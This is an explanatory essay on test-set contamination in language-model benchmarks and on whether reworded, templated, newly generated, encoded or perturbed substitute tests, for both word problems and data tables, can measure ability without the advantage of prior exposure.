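# Generated look-alike data as a held-out test: can synthetic substitutes remove contamination from capability evaluations?

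## Why a seen test misleads, and what a substitute has to do

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI models. They are rarely interested in the tasks themselves. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school word problems, which few people need a language model to solve. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) separates the ability of interest (mathematical reasoning in several steps) from the task that stands in for it (answering the word problems) and from the metric (whether the model's answer exactly matches the answer key, the stored list of correct answers). A score is useful only to the extent that it is evidence about the ability.

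That evidence is weaker if the model's training data contained the test items or close equivalents, a problem called contamination. Language models are prone to it because their developers train them on text from the web, where most benchmarks are also published. One remedy is to replace the published test (the original) with an altered or newly generated copy (the substitute) that requires the same ability but that the model cannot recognise.

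### The held-out test, and why publication now spoils it

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which comes from the same source as the original but plays no part in building the model. In classical machine learning, a researcher collects examples, splits them at random, fits the model to one part and scores it on the other. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. A large model can fit its training examples through accidental correlations, so a good score on those examples proves little. But if the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the correlations that held in training also hold in the test, and the score is a reasonable estimate of the model's performance on future data of that kind.

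*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts how statisticians said the test set should be locked away, but machine-learning researchers posted theirs online for anyone to download. This did surprisingly little harm. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, the photo-classification benchmark central to the field in the 2010s, the models kept nearly the same ranking. But those models usually learned from a training set that somebody had chosen and could inspect, whereas a language model learns from whatever the web crawl collected.

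*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes by which test items enter a model's training data. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses huge scrapes of the web that may include the benchmark. Post-training then adds human-written or machine-written examples, some of which resemble the test tasks. Developers search for overlaps, but the datasets are too large to clean completely, and many companies keep theirs secret.

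Unlike most language models, Olmo 3 has public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had filtered the data in the standard way and had reported ZebraLogic scores; it has since fixed the error. This doesn't make Olmo worse than its closed competitors, because outsiders cannot search their training data for the same problem.

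A model's exposure gain, the part of its score that comes from having seen the original test, depends on how many copies of the test were in its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports training runs with different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. Further training on fresh text reduced the gain. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how many copies the training data contained.

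The direct way to prevent contamination is to keep the test secret. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a programme that runs submitted models on unreleased data in a sealed-off computing environment. It opened in July with three tests and results from one model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends keeping questions or answers private. But outsiders cannot check a secret test's questions for errors or repeat the test. Secrecy is also easily lost. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that standard, a private test can be used only once on any model that sits behind a company's interface.

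### What a model can carry over

Exposure can leave several different things behind in a model, and a substitute that removes one of them may leave the others in place.

The crudest form of contamination is exposure to the exact item with its answer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) recounts an older experiment on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-4 was given questions with one answer option missing and supplied that option word for word 57% of the time. Knowing a subject does not normally reveal the exact wording of an option, so GPT-4 was presumably recalling much of this from memory.

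A model may also have been trained on a semantic duplicate, a text with the same content as a test item in different words. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training text containing a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. They searched all of Olmo's post-training data but only 1% of its pre-training data, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text, and the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

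Chen and colleagues count rewording as contamination but note that this is debated, because a correct answer to a reworded question could come from memory or from reasoning. The debate matters for substitutes because a paraphrased test consists of semantic duplicates of the original. If training on duplicates improves a model's score on the original test, training on the original may well improve its score on them.

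Knowledge of the dataset as a whole is harder to detect. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at the data-science competition site Kaggle, write that every major language model they had tested knew the contents of standard Kaggle datasets in detail. With such knowledge, a model could pick out the important columns of a data table before reading a row. Something similar can happen with question sets. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, and its accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%. Accuracy on the half it had seen reached 87.9%, so memory of particular items explains almost none of the gain. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, which suggests that the model had learned something about MuSR in particular. This is not conclusive, because random guessing on the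 detective puzzles gives about 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have registered. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, which may account for part of the gain. In the same experiment with exact copies, accuracy on unseen items rose by 6.5 points on ZebraLogic and 2.4 on MBPP.

Models can also score higher because they have practiced the kind of task a test uses, without having seen any of its items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same amount of training computation by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, the difference shrank to about half a point. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag,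 newer models had no significant advantage under the usual scoring, which uses the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. They had a large advantage when the same questions were recast as multiple choice, a change that memory of the items can hardly explain.

People disagree on whether practice of this sort is contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that it "is not a malpractice", but that it distorts comparisons unless every model has had the same amount. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "task contamination", because a model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by habit. The International Network's guidance also counts training on a benchmark's formats, as well as its contents, as a contamination risk.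 *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that any threshold for a sufficiently new task is debatable, since prior exposure and wording strongly affect how people do on cognitive tests too.

Much of the disagreement is about what the score is for. Practice doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can do grade-school arithmetic, but it does matter to someone comparing how well two models reason on unfamiliar problems, if one practised more. Practice on other problems raises scores too, even though it isn't contamination if that term means having test items or close equivalents in the training data.

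### Same task, new data

Generated substitutes are meant to keep the task the same while changing the data enough that the model cannot recognise it. A generator, which may be a simple program, a statistical model or another language model, makes the substitutes from the original data. It might reword a question, change its numbers, or write a new one that follows the same pattern.

How much a substitute should change the original test depends on what the model may have learned from it. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, as a score that is inflated relative to other models and does not generalise, and classifies it by how far the inflation extends. If a model does well on the original but badly on a paraphrase, it has memorised the wording. If it does well on the paraphrase but fails on new items of the same sort, it has learned the particular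 items. If it also does well on new items but fails on a different benchmark for the same task, it has learned the benchmark. The benefit of practising the task largely survives all of these changes, because the task stays the same. A generated substitute is therefore the wrong tool for correcting unequal practice, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to address by training models equally.

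The proposal appeals mainly because good tests are expensive to make. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in their fields, cost over $120,000, or roughly $270 a question. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, had $500,000 set aside for collecting its questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* and also argue that benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K are already good and reflect the questions people ask in their fields, so retiring them wastes sound work. An expensive test also starts to lose its value as soon as it is published, and a developer may eventually abandon it, as OpenAI did with the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

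Benchmark makers often reuse old data. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, while 7.7% took their items solely from another benchmark. (Their recommendations cite a different figure, 38.2%, for reuse of previous benchmarks or human exams.) Reused data may already have appeared in models' training data. The review advises benchmark makers to test for contamination, hold some items out, and check whether the source material, or anything like it, appears in common training collections. It also advises anyone who adapts an older dataset to explain the changes and report scores on both versions. Bean and colleagues prefer new datasets to reused ones, which is sound advice for benchmark makers who can afford to build them.

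### What a score gap contains

The score gap is the model's score on the original test minus its score on the substitute. It is a mistake to attribute the whole gap to contamination.

Consider first a clean model, one known, or shown as far as tests allow, not to have seen the original. It may still score differently on the two tests. The average drop across clean models is the change in difficulty. One model may drop more or less than the average for reasons unrelated to exposure, perhaps because the new phrasing happens to suit it, and that is a shift specific to the model. Each test also has a limited number of questions, so luck plays a part. For a model that did see the original, the exposure gain comes on top:

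> score gap = exposure gain + change in difficulty + shift specific to that model + sampling noise

Suppose a model scores 80 on the original and 72 on the substitute. Even if the other two terms are zero, the 8-point gap could be 5 points from exposure and 3 from added difficulty, 8 from added difficulty alone, or 11 from exposure, partly offset by a substitute that is 3 points easier. We can't tell from the two scores alone which of these is correct.

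Dekoninck and colleagues give an example of how misleading the raw gap can be. A model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on the comparison test, a gap of 12 points. They use reference models' scores on both tests to estimate the gap expected without contamination. By that estimate, a model that scores 60% on the comparison test should score only 37% on the original, which makes the comparison test 23 points easier. Contamination therefore raised the model's original score from 37% to 72%, an inflation of 35 points, nearly three times the raw gap.

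Noise is also substantial. On two independent tests of GPQA's size, the gap between scores of 80 and 72 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 14 points. Building the substitute question by question from the original narrows the interval, because a model tends to get the same questions right in both versions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

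More questions reduce the noise. To address the other terms, the substitute itself has to remove the exposure gain, keep the difficulty the same, and avoid favouring any model.

The identity assumes that the first requirement is met. If exposure still adds 2 of its 5 points on the substitute, the model scores 74 there and the gap falls to 6. A reader who takes the gap as a measure of contamination will then conclude that there was less of it, when the gap shrank because the substitute removed only part of the effect of exposure.

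A change in difficulty matters less if the aim is only to rank models. Suppose a clean model scores 76 on the original test and 73 on the substitute, while the contaminated model scores 80 and 72. The original ranks the contaminated model first, but without exposure that model would have scored 75. The substitute is 3 points harder for both models, so it ranks them correctly. The added difficulty still distorts comparisons with older scores or human results, as well as estimates of exposure taken directly from the gap between a model's two scores.

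These two requirements can conflict. Sun and colleagues observe that leaving the test unchanged preserves everything about it, including the advantage of having seen it, while replacing GSM8K with history questions may remove both that advantage and the mathematics. They measure the two requirements as contamination resistance and fidelity.

A generated test that favours some models damages rankings more than one that is simply harder, because it changes models' scores by different amounts, which an average correction cannot undo. This favouring can also come from unintended details. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle competition in which entrants had to find artificial signals among radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had matched the averages and spreads of the artificial signals to the real background, but their code stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision,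 and the tiny difference was enough to tell the two apart. A model that picks up a similar trace in a generated test scores higher for a reason unrelated to the task.

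## How written questions are altered or replaced

Methods of altering a written question differ mainly in how much of the original they keep. This also determines where the answer key comes from, because a new question can't reuse the original answer the way a light edit can. In an example from GSM8K, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls came in the tube? The other toys add up to 48, so the answer is 14.

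### Rewording

The lightest methods change how a published question is presented while trying to keep what it asks. Sun and colleagues list eleven such edits. A program or language model can swap words for synonyms, rearrange the syntax, add typing errors, or insert a relevant scenario or irrelevant text, such as a web link, before the question. It can translate the question into Chinese or French, or into Chinese and back into English (back-translation). In a multiple-choice test, it can also reword the options, shuffle them or add wrong ones.

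Some published methods combine these edits. Clean-Eval changes the syntax, substitutes synonyms and back-translates. ITD adds a relevant scenario, changes the syntax and the words, and rewords the options. MPA makes all of ITD's edits, then adds wrong options and shuffles all the options.

The answer key carries over from the original, except that the letters are updated if the options are shuffled. Rewording takes little effort because nobody works out the answers again, but an edit that accidentally changes a question's meaning leaves a wrong answer in the key. Sun and colleagues found a case in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The original question asks at what age you can vote. MPA's version opens with remarks about democratic principles and then asks about the United States, which makes the original answer incorrect.

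A reworded toy problem might describe a boy with 31 blocks, 8 plush animals and 9 stacking rings, who owns 62 toys after getting a tube of bouncy balls, and ask how many balls were in the tube. The four numbers, their order and the answer, 14, are the same as in the original, so a model that had memorised any of them could use them. Rewording can also make the answer key wrong. If the new version adds a toy train that the boy already owned, the correct answer becomes 13, but the key still lists 14. Light edits of this kind mostly preserve which questions a model that hasn't seen the originals gets right, but they do little to remove the advantage of a model that has.

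### Templates

A template turns the names and numbers in a question into variables. The best-known example comes from Apple, where Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote templates for 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. They gave each variable a range of allowed values and added conditions to keep the problem sensible, for instance that a division must give a whole number. A program then draws new values and computes the answer by formula. For the toy problem the formula is

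> balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

One draw might give 46 blocks, 27 animals, 38 rings and a total of 231, so the answer is 120. Remembering the original answer, 14, no longer helps. But the story is the same, and a model that recognises it may also remember to add the three numbers and subtract the sum from the total.

The formula prevents errors in the answer key, but a mistake in the template recurs in every copy. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore checked that each template gave the original answer with the original values, and they read ten random samples from each. After testing the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

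Each of the 100 templates produced 50 variants, which made 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. Of the 25 models in the published table, 22 had a lower average score on the variants than on the 100 originals. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

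### How much of the GSM-Symbolic drop is real

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of the originals right, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 93%, and its 82.1% on the variants is within that range. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed the published scores for 25 models in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that only three models did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they tested small groups of less closely related models together.

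Even these four results need some care. In the GSM-Symbolic table, Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same variant score, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. Gemma-7b, one of the three models that did worse, also has exactly the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version, despite a 17-point difference on the originals. One row in each pair may be a copying mistake.

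Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They treat the score on the original questions as an exact number, and by their test most of the drops are significant. They argue that anyone who truly understands a question will solve every renamed copy of it, so an ideal reasoner's results shouldn't vary by chance. They also concede that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument doesn't help much in interpreting the drops, though it may be fair as a definition of understanding. An uncontaminated model that makes occasional mistakes will miss different questions in each of the 50 tests, and the original set is in effect one more such test. Compared with the spread across the variants, Gemma2-9b's original score is high, about 2.6 standard deviations above its average. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average.

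The critics' test has the opposite fault. It treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions, although they share templates, and so it can miss real differences. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dealt with this by rerunning 20 of the open models and fitting a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant difference between originals and variants. Chance alone would produce about one in 20 at the threshold they used, so noise is not the whole story. (Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which fits the suspicion about the table.)

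But the variants also contain larger numbers. In the published toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot generate the original problem, with its 62 toys and 14 balls. Długosz and colleagues measured the load of numbers in a question by adding up their logarithms:

> γ = Σ log₁₀(n), over all whole numbers n written as digits in the question

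γ is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.0 for the variant with 231 toys. Across the whole dataset, the variants' numbers are significantly larger than the originals'. When the analysis accounted for γ, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem. Many draws fail the conditions, so they widened the ranges to get enough that passed, and they argued that models handle numbers of this size well. In Gemma2-9b's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over a problem with three or four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, out of a total drop of nearly 8. Number size matters more for a model that is weaker at arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get every calculation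 in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

The prompt also matters. The models saw eight worked examples before each question. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in those examples, either in different words or as Python code, the drop was no longer statistically significant for five of the eight affected models. There may still be an effect in those five, especially since the test had only 100 original questions. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the only explanation they could find was patterns learnt in training. The drop therefore seems to come partly from chance and partly from larger numbers, and contamination could explain the rest in a few models. All of these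 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also used their templates to make harder tests. In one, called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but should not change the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Apple did not release this dataset, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar clauses for 945 questions and reproduced the large drop. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of those clauses to be truly irrelevant. One that it rejected gave a different weight for the same bags "last season". On the 117 questions whose clauses it accepted, the drop was at most 2 points and not distinguishable from zero.

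That is good evidence that many of the model-written clauses made the answer key doubtful, but weaker evidence about Apple's own clauses, which nobody outside the company can inspect. The filter may also have kept the clauses that language models most easily ignore. A second model used as a judge passed 36% of the clauses, three times as many.

### New questions in the same style

A generator can also use the original question only as a pattern. Sun and colleagues describe a method called mimicking, in which a strong language model writes a question in a similar style about different concepts. In three related methods, the model turns the original into a question that tests recall, practical application or analysis. The model also writes the answer key, because the original answer no longer applies.

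For the toy problem, a mimicking model might describe a bakery with 24 rolls, 15 muffins and 18 scones, where a tray of croissants brings the total to 80. The question is how many croissants were on the tray, and the answer is 23. The new problem replaces the child, the toys and all the numbers, keeping only the solution pattern and the general style of GSM8K. A model could still benefit from having practised many problems with the same solution pattern.

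The generator may also get the sum wrong, or leave it unclear whether the bakery sold anything in the meantime. Or it may write a question that needs different skills. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce when they react, and the new one asks how this reaction compares with other acid-base reactions. The new question is much harder to answer, and harder to grade.

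One way to get a more reliable answer key is to write the solution before the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a system in which one language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes a chain of steps and then a question that those steps answer. For the bakery problem, it would start with 24 + 15 + 18 = 57 and 80 − 57 = 23, then write the question about croissants. A second model (Claude Opus 4.6) checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and sends faulty questions back for repair.

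The system generates questions from textbooks, so they don't replace those in any particular test, but the same procedure could start from an old question. Experts solved a random tenth of the problems and found errors in 3% of those on machine learning and none of those on finance. Earlier studies found error rates of 5% in GSM8K and 6.5% in MMLU. However, checking took the experts about 24 minutes per problem and 118 hours in all, which reduces the savings that make generated tests attractive.

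### MMLU-CF: new questions, rewritten, with half kept closed

Microsoft researchers combined several of these ideas with secrecy in *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a replacement for MMLU with 20,000 multiple-choice questions ("CF" stands for "contamination-free"). They extracted 2.7 million questions with answers from more than 200 billion web documents, rather than rewriting MMLU's own questions, and cleaning reduced these to about 1.6 million. GPT-4o rated the difficulty from 0 to 9, and the team sampled 50,000 questions centred on level 6. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then scored each one for clarity, accuracy and safety, and the team drew the final questions from those that averaged above 4 out of 5.

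The sources were public, so models might have seen these questions too, and the team altered them for that reason. GPT-4o reworded each question, and a program shuffled the options. The program then had a 50% chance of replacing one option with "None of the other choices". If it removed the right answer, the new option became correct.

The answer key comes from the websites, and language models are the main check on it. Volunteers compared 100 reworded questions with their originals and judged about 99% successful, and the paper reports a final accuracy of 99.5% from a manual review of 200 questions. The 42 sample questions printed in the paper seem less accurate. One asks for the advantages of electron-beam welding and offers absence of porosity, clean welds, less distortion and "All of these", but the key gives only clean welds. Another asks what a diode can do and lists rectifier and demodulator,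 both common uses, but the key accepts only demodulator.

Every model scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. GPT-4o went from 88.0% to 73.4%, and OpenAI's o1 from 92.3% to 80.3%. It would be easy to take these drops for contamination, but Zhao and colleagues also applied their alterations to MMLU itself, which allows a finer comparison. These are GPT-4o's scores after each step:

| Alterations so far | MMLU's questions | MMLU-CF's questions |
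|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Reworded | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| Reworded, shuffled and an option sometimes replaced | 79.8% | 73.4% |

More than half of the 14.6-point drop came from using different questions, before any were altered. These questions were also harder by design, since almost a third of MMLU's questions rate below level 4. Replacing an option accounts for another 4.5 points, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this step makes questions more difficult. The results for rewording and shuffling are more informative because, in their view, these changes don't affect difficulty. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions. If the extra 1.1 points reflect memory of MMLU's wording, the effect is small. The same calculation gives 1.6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8b.

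The rankings also changed, though the top five models kept their order. Among models that moved at least three places, the seven that fell dropped 5.1 places on average and the nine that rose gained 3.8. Zhao and colleagues see this difference as a possible sign of contamination. But places lost and gained have to balance over the whole list, so one would expect longer falls when fewer models fall than rise.

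The team published 10,000 of the questions as a validation set and kept the other 10,000 closed as the test set. The two halves have similar subjects and difficulty, and before publication a model's scores on them differed by less than 1 point in about 96% of cases. If a later model does clearly better on the published half, its developer probably trained it on those questions.

The alarm is not very sensitive, since chance alone can produce a gap of about 1.3 points between two tests of this size. It also detects only an advantage on the open half. A model that saw the source websites gains equally on both halves, as does one that learns something general from the open questions. In the MuSR experiment, an extreme case of such general learning, training on half of the benchmark left Olmo 3 almost equally good at both halves, so this kind of alarm would have shown a gap of only 0.6 points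 despite a gain of 21. Such a large general gain should be less likely on MMLU-CF, because its questions are more varied than MuSR's.

Developers can have a model scored by giving Microsoft access to it over a network. The questions in the test half then pass through the developer's servers, which makes it difficult to keep them closed.

### Publishing an encoding instead of the text

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a test in a form that models can answer but people cannot read. The proposal relies on a difference between how language models learn and how they answer. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts each token from the ones before it and adjusts itself according to its errors, so it needs the tokens themselves. To answer a question, it needs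 only what it has computed from them. Each of its layers produces two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Software normally stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole question for every word of its answer.

The benchmark's makers would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish

> (keys and values from every layer, the last token's state just before the final layer, the answer in plain text)

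The anchor model can continue from there as if it had just processed the question. Any other model needs a translation, because its internal numbers mean different things. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a linear map from the anchor's internal space to the other model's, which would work for every test encoded with that anchor. They base this on research in which a network made by joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another still worked well. A poor translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the effect would probably be smallest for models that resemble the anchor.

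The encodings are large. In a poster, Al-Lawati and colleagues report that MMLU takes up about 3.7 gigabytes, even after compression that keeps only 12% of the stored entries. They also acknowledge attacks that reconstruct the text from keys and values. These attacks work mainly on an older design of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, and the suggested defences include adding noise or withholding the anchor model's weights. Tasks that involve several turns or require a model to act as an agent would need further adaptation.

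The claim that nobody can train on such a release looks too strong. An encoding that lets a model answer a question may well let it repeat the question on request, which would recover the text. A developer might not need the text, however. The answer's tokens depend on the question only through the published keys and values, and the answers are in plain text, so a developer could train a model to produce the right answer from the same encodings the test would later present. The scheme would therefore prevent accidental collection by web crawlers more reliably than deliberate cheating.

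The method also protects only questions that have not yet appeared as text, because a model that has memorised the toy problem would presumably recognise it from an encoding too.

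## Altered and synthetic copies of data tables

Data tables are easier to disguise than written questions, because small changes to the numbers barely affect the task. Usually, a model is given most of the values in a row and predicts the missing one. Iris, a popular practice table, lists four measurements and the species for each of 150 flowers. If a copy lists a petal as 1.3 centimetres long instead of 1.4, the measurements still fit the same species, but the row no longer matches the one on the web.

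Such tables usually circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line, so web crawls collect them along with other text.

### How much of a table a model remembers

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for memory of eleven tables in four ways:

- In the header test, the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones exactly.
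- Row completion works the same way but starts from a random place in the file.
- Feature completion gives every value in a row except one that is nearly unique, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals.
- The first-token test asks only for the beginning of the next row, so that researchers can compare the model's success rate with that of a statistical guess.

GPT-4 completed 125 of 136 rows from Iris and 222 of 250 from Titanic, a passenger list that beginners use to practise predicting who survived. In a table of diabetes patients, it supplied 243 of 250 values from a column with three decimal places. Nobody can work out such decimals from the other columns, so the model had almost certainly seen them. GPT-4 could also continue the opening rows of Adult, a census table for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, but it completed none of 250 random rows. The opening rows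 often appear in notebooks that people post online.

Failing these tests proves much less than passing them. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports repeating the tests on newer models, none of which could reconstruct more than a trace of the Adult or Titanic tables. On Iris, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows and a Llama model with 8 billion completed 5. Adult and Titanic are so common online that the models had very probably seen both, and the paper concludes that word-for-word recall is an unreliable sign of contamination.

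A model can know a table well without being able to recite it. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* by Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), distinguishes knowledge about a dataset (such as its column names), learning of its distribution (which values tend to go together) and memorisation of its rows. For the Adult dataset, GPT-4 showed knowledge and learning but could not recite random rows. The distinction matters for substitutes because changing the digits in a table interferes mainly with memorised rows.

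### Four versions of one table

To find out whether this memory raises scores, Bordt and colleagues gave the models each table in four versions. In their illustration for Iris, the first row looks like this:

| Version | Two of the four measurements in the first row | Does the prompt name the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length 5.1, petal_length 1.4 | Yes |
| Perturbed | sepal_length 5.2, petal_length 1.3 | Yes |
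| Task | Length of Sepal (cm) 5.21, Length of Petal (cm) 1.30 | No |
| Statistical | X1 2.65, X3 4.69 | No |

The perturbed version changes the numbers by about 1% and replaces anything that identifies a row, such as a passenger's name. The task version also renames columns and categories without changing their meaning. The statistical version leaves only rescaled numbers under meaningless labels. In each case the model saw 20 rows with their answers before predicting the answer for a new row.

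These are GPT-4's accuracies on the five well-known tables, in per cent. The last column gives the lowest and highest score of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, across the four versions:

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 78–79 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 77–78 |
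| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 97–98 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97–98 |

GPT-4 lost an average of 6 points between the original and the task version, and Titanic accounts for half of that average. GPT-4 lost 16 points on Titanic, 14 of them at the first step, when the researchers changed the digits and names. A model that has memorised the passenger list can use a name to recall whether that person survived. On Adult, whose random rows GPT-4 could not recite, it lost only 2 points.

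The same changes made no significant difference on five tables that the models were unlikely to have seen. One of them, ACS Income, comes from a 2022 survey and closely resembles Adult. GPT-4 scored 78% on the original and perturbed versions of ACS Income and 77% on the task version.

Anyone who tested only the original files would have overrated GPT-4. On those files, it beat logistic regression on Titanic and Iris (the paper's text says three tables, but its figures show two). On the task versions, it beat it only on Titanic, by one point.

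Other models lost less in the published scores. GPT-3.5 dropped by about 3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, on which Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment, dropped by about the same amount. The Llama and Gemma models had apparently memorised little beyond the opening rows of most tables, with Iris as the exception. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show that the effect exists but not how large it is in current models.

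### Why logistic regression is a good control

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the columns and converts it into a probability. It learns the weights only from the rows it is given, so it is a clean model by construction. Bordt and colleagues trained it from scratch on each version, and did the same with gradient-boosted trees, a stronger method that combines many small decision trees. On the five well-known tables, neither method's accuracy varied by more than about 2 points between versions.

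If the alterations had made the iris species harder to tell apart, these methods would have done worse too. They didn't, so added difficulty cannot easily explain GPT-4's losses. Most other tests of substitutes lack such a control. For a written question, it is hard to find a capable model that has certainly never seen the original, but anyone can train such a model for a table in seconds.

Logistic regression is an incomplete control, however, because it ignores column names, while a language model can use them. The task and statistical versions of ACS Income were equally hard for logistic regression, but GPT-4 fell from 77% on the first to 57% on the second, although it had probably never seen the table. It could no longer apply what it knew about jobs, education and pay, which is a legitimate part of the ability for many purposes. A designer therefore also needs to test language models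 on altered and unaltered versions of tables that they haven't seen.

Keeping the names also has a drawback. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that contamination effects appear in tables with meaningful column names or categories, which are also the tables where general knowledge helps. The same paper found only one study of a language model for tables that explicitly dealt with contamination. It also points to TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions using only artificial tables. Because it never trained on real tables, TabPFN could serve as a stronger clean model than logistic regression, although it too uses the values rather than the names.

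### Sampling a whole new table

A fully synthetic copy is meant to contain no original rows at all. A generator estimates the table's joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs, and then draws new rows from the estimate. It can do so one column at a time:

> P(age, education, income) = P(age) × P(education, given age) × P(income, given age and education)

In *Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a Python program that generates synthetic rows for the Adult dataset. The model sees no real rows and works from a summary of how the columns depend on one another. The program first draws years of education, family relationship and age, then fills in the remaining columns, such as income, with values that fit those already drawn.

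Other generators work differently. SMOTE picks a real row and one of its near neighbours, then places a new row between them. Diffusion models gradually add noise to real rows, learn to reverse the process, and then turn pure noise into new rows. Some systems write each row out as text and have a language model continue the list.

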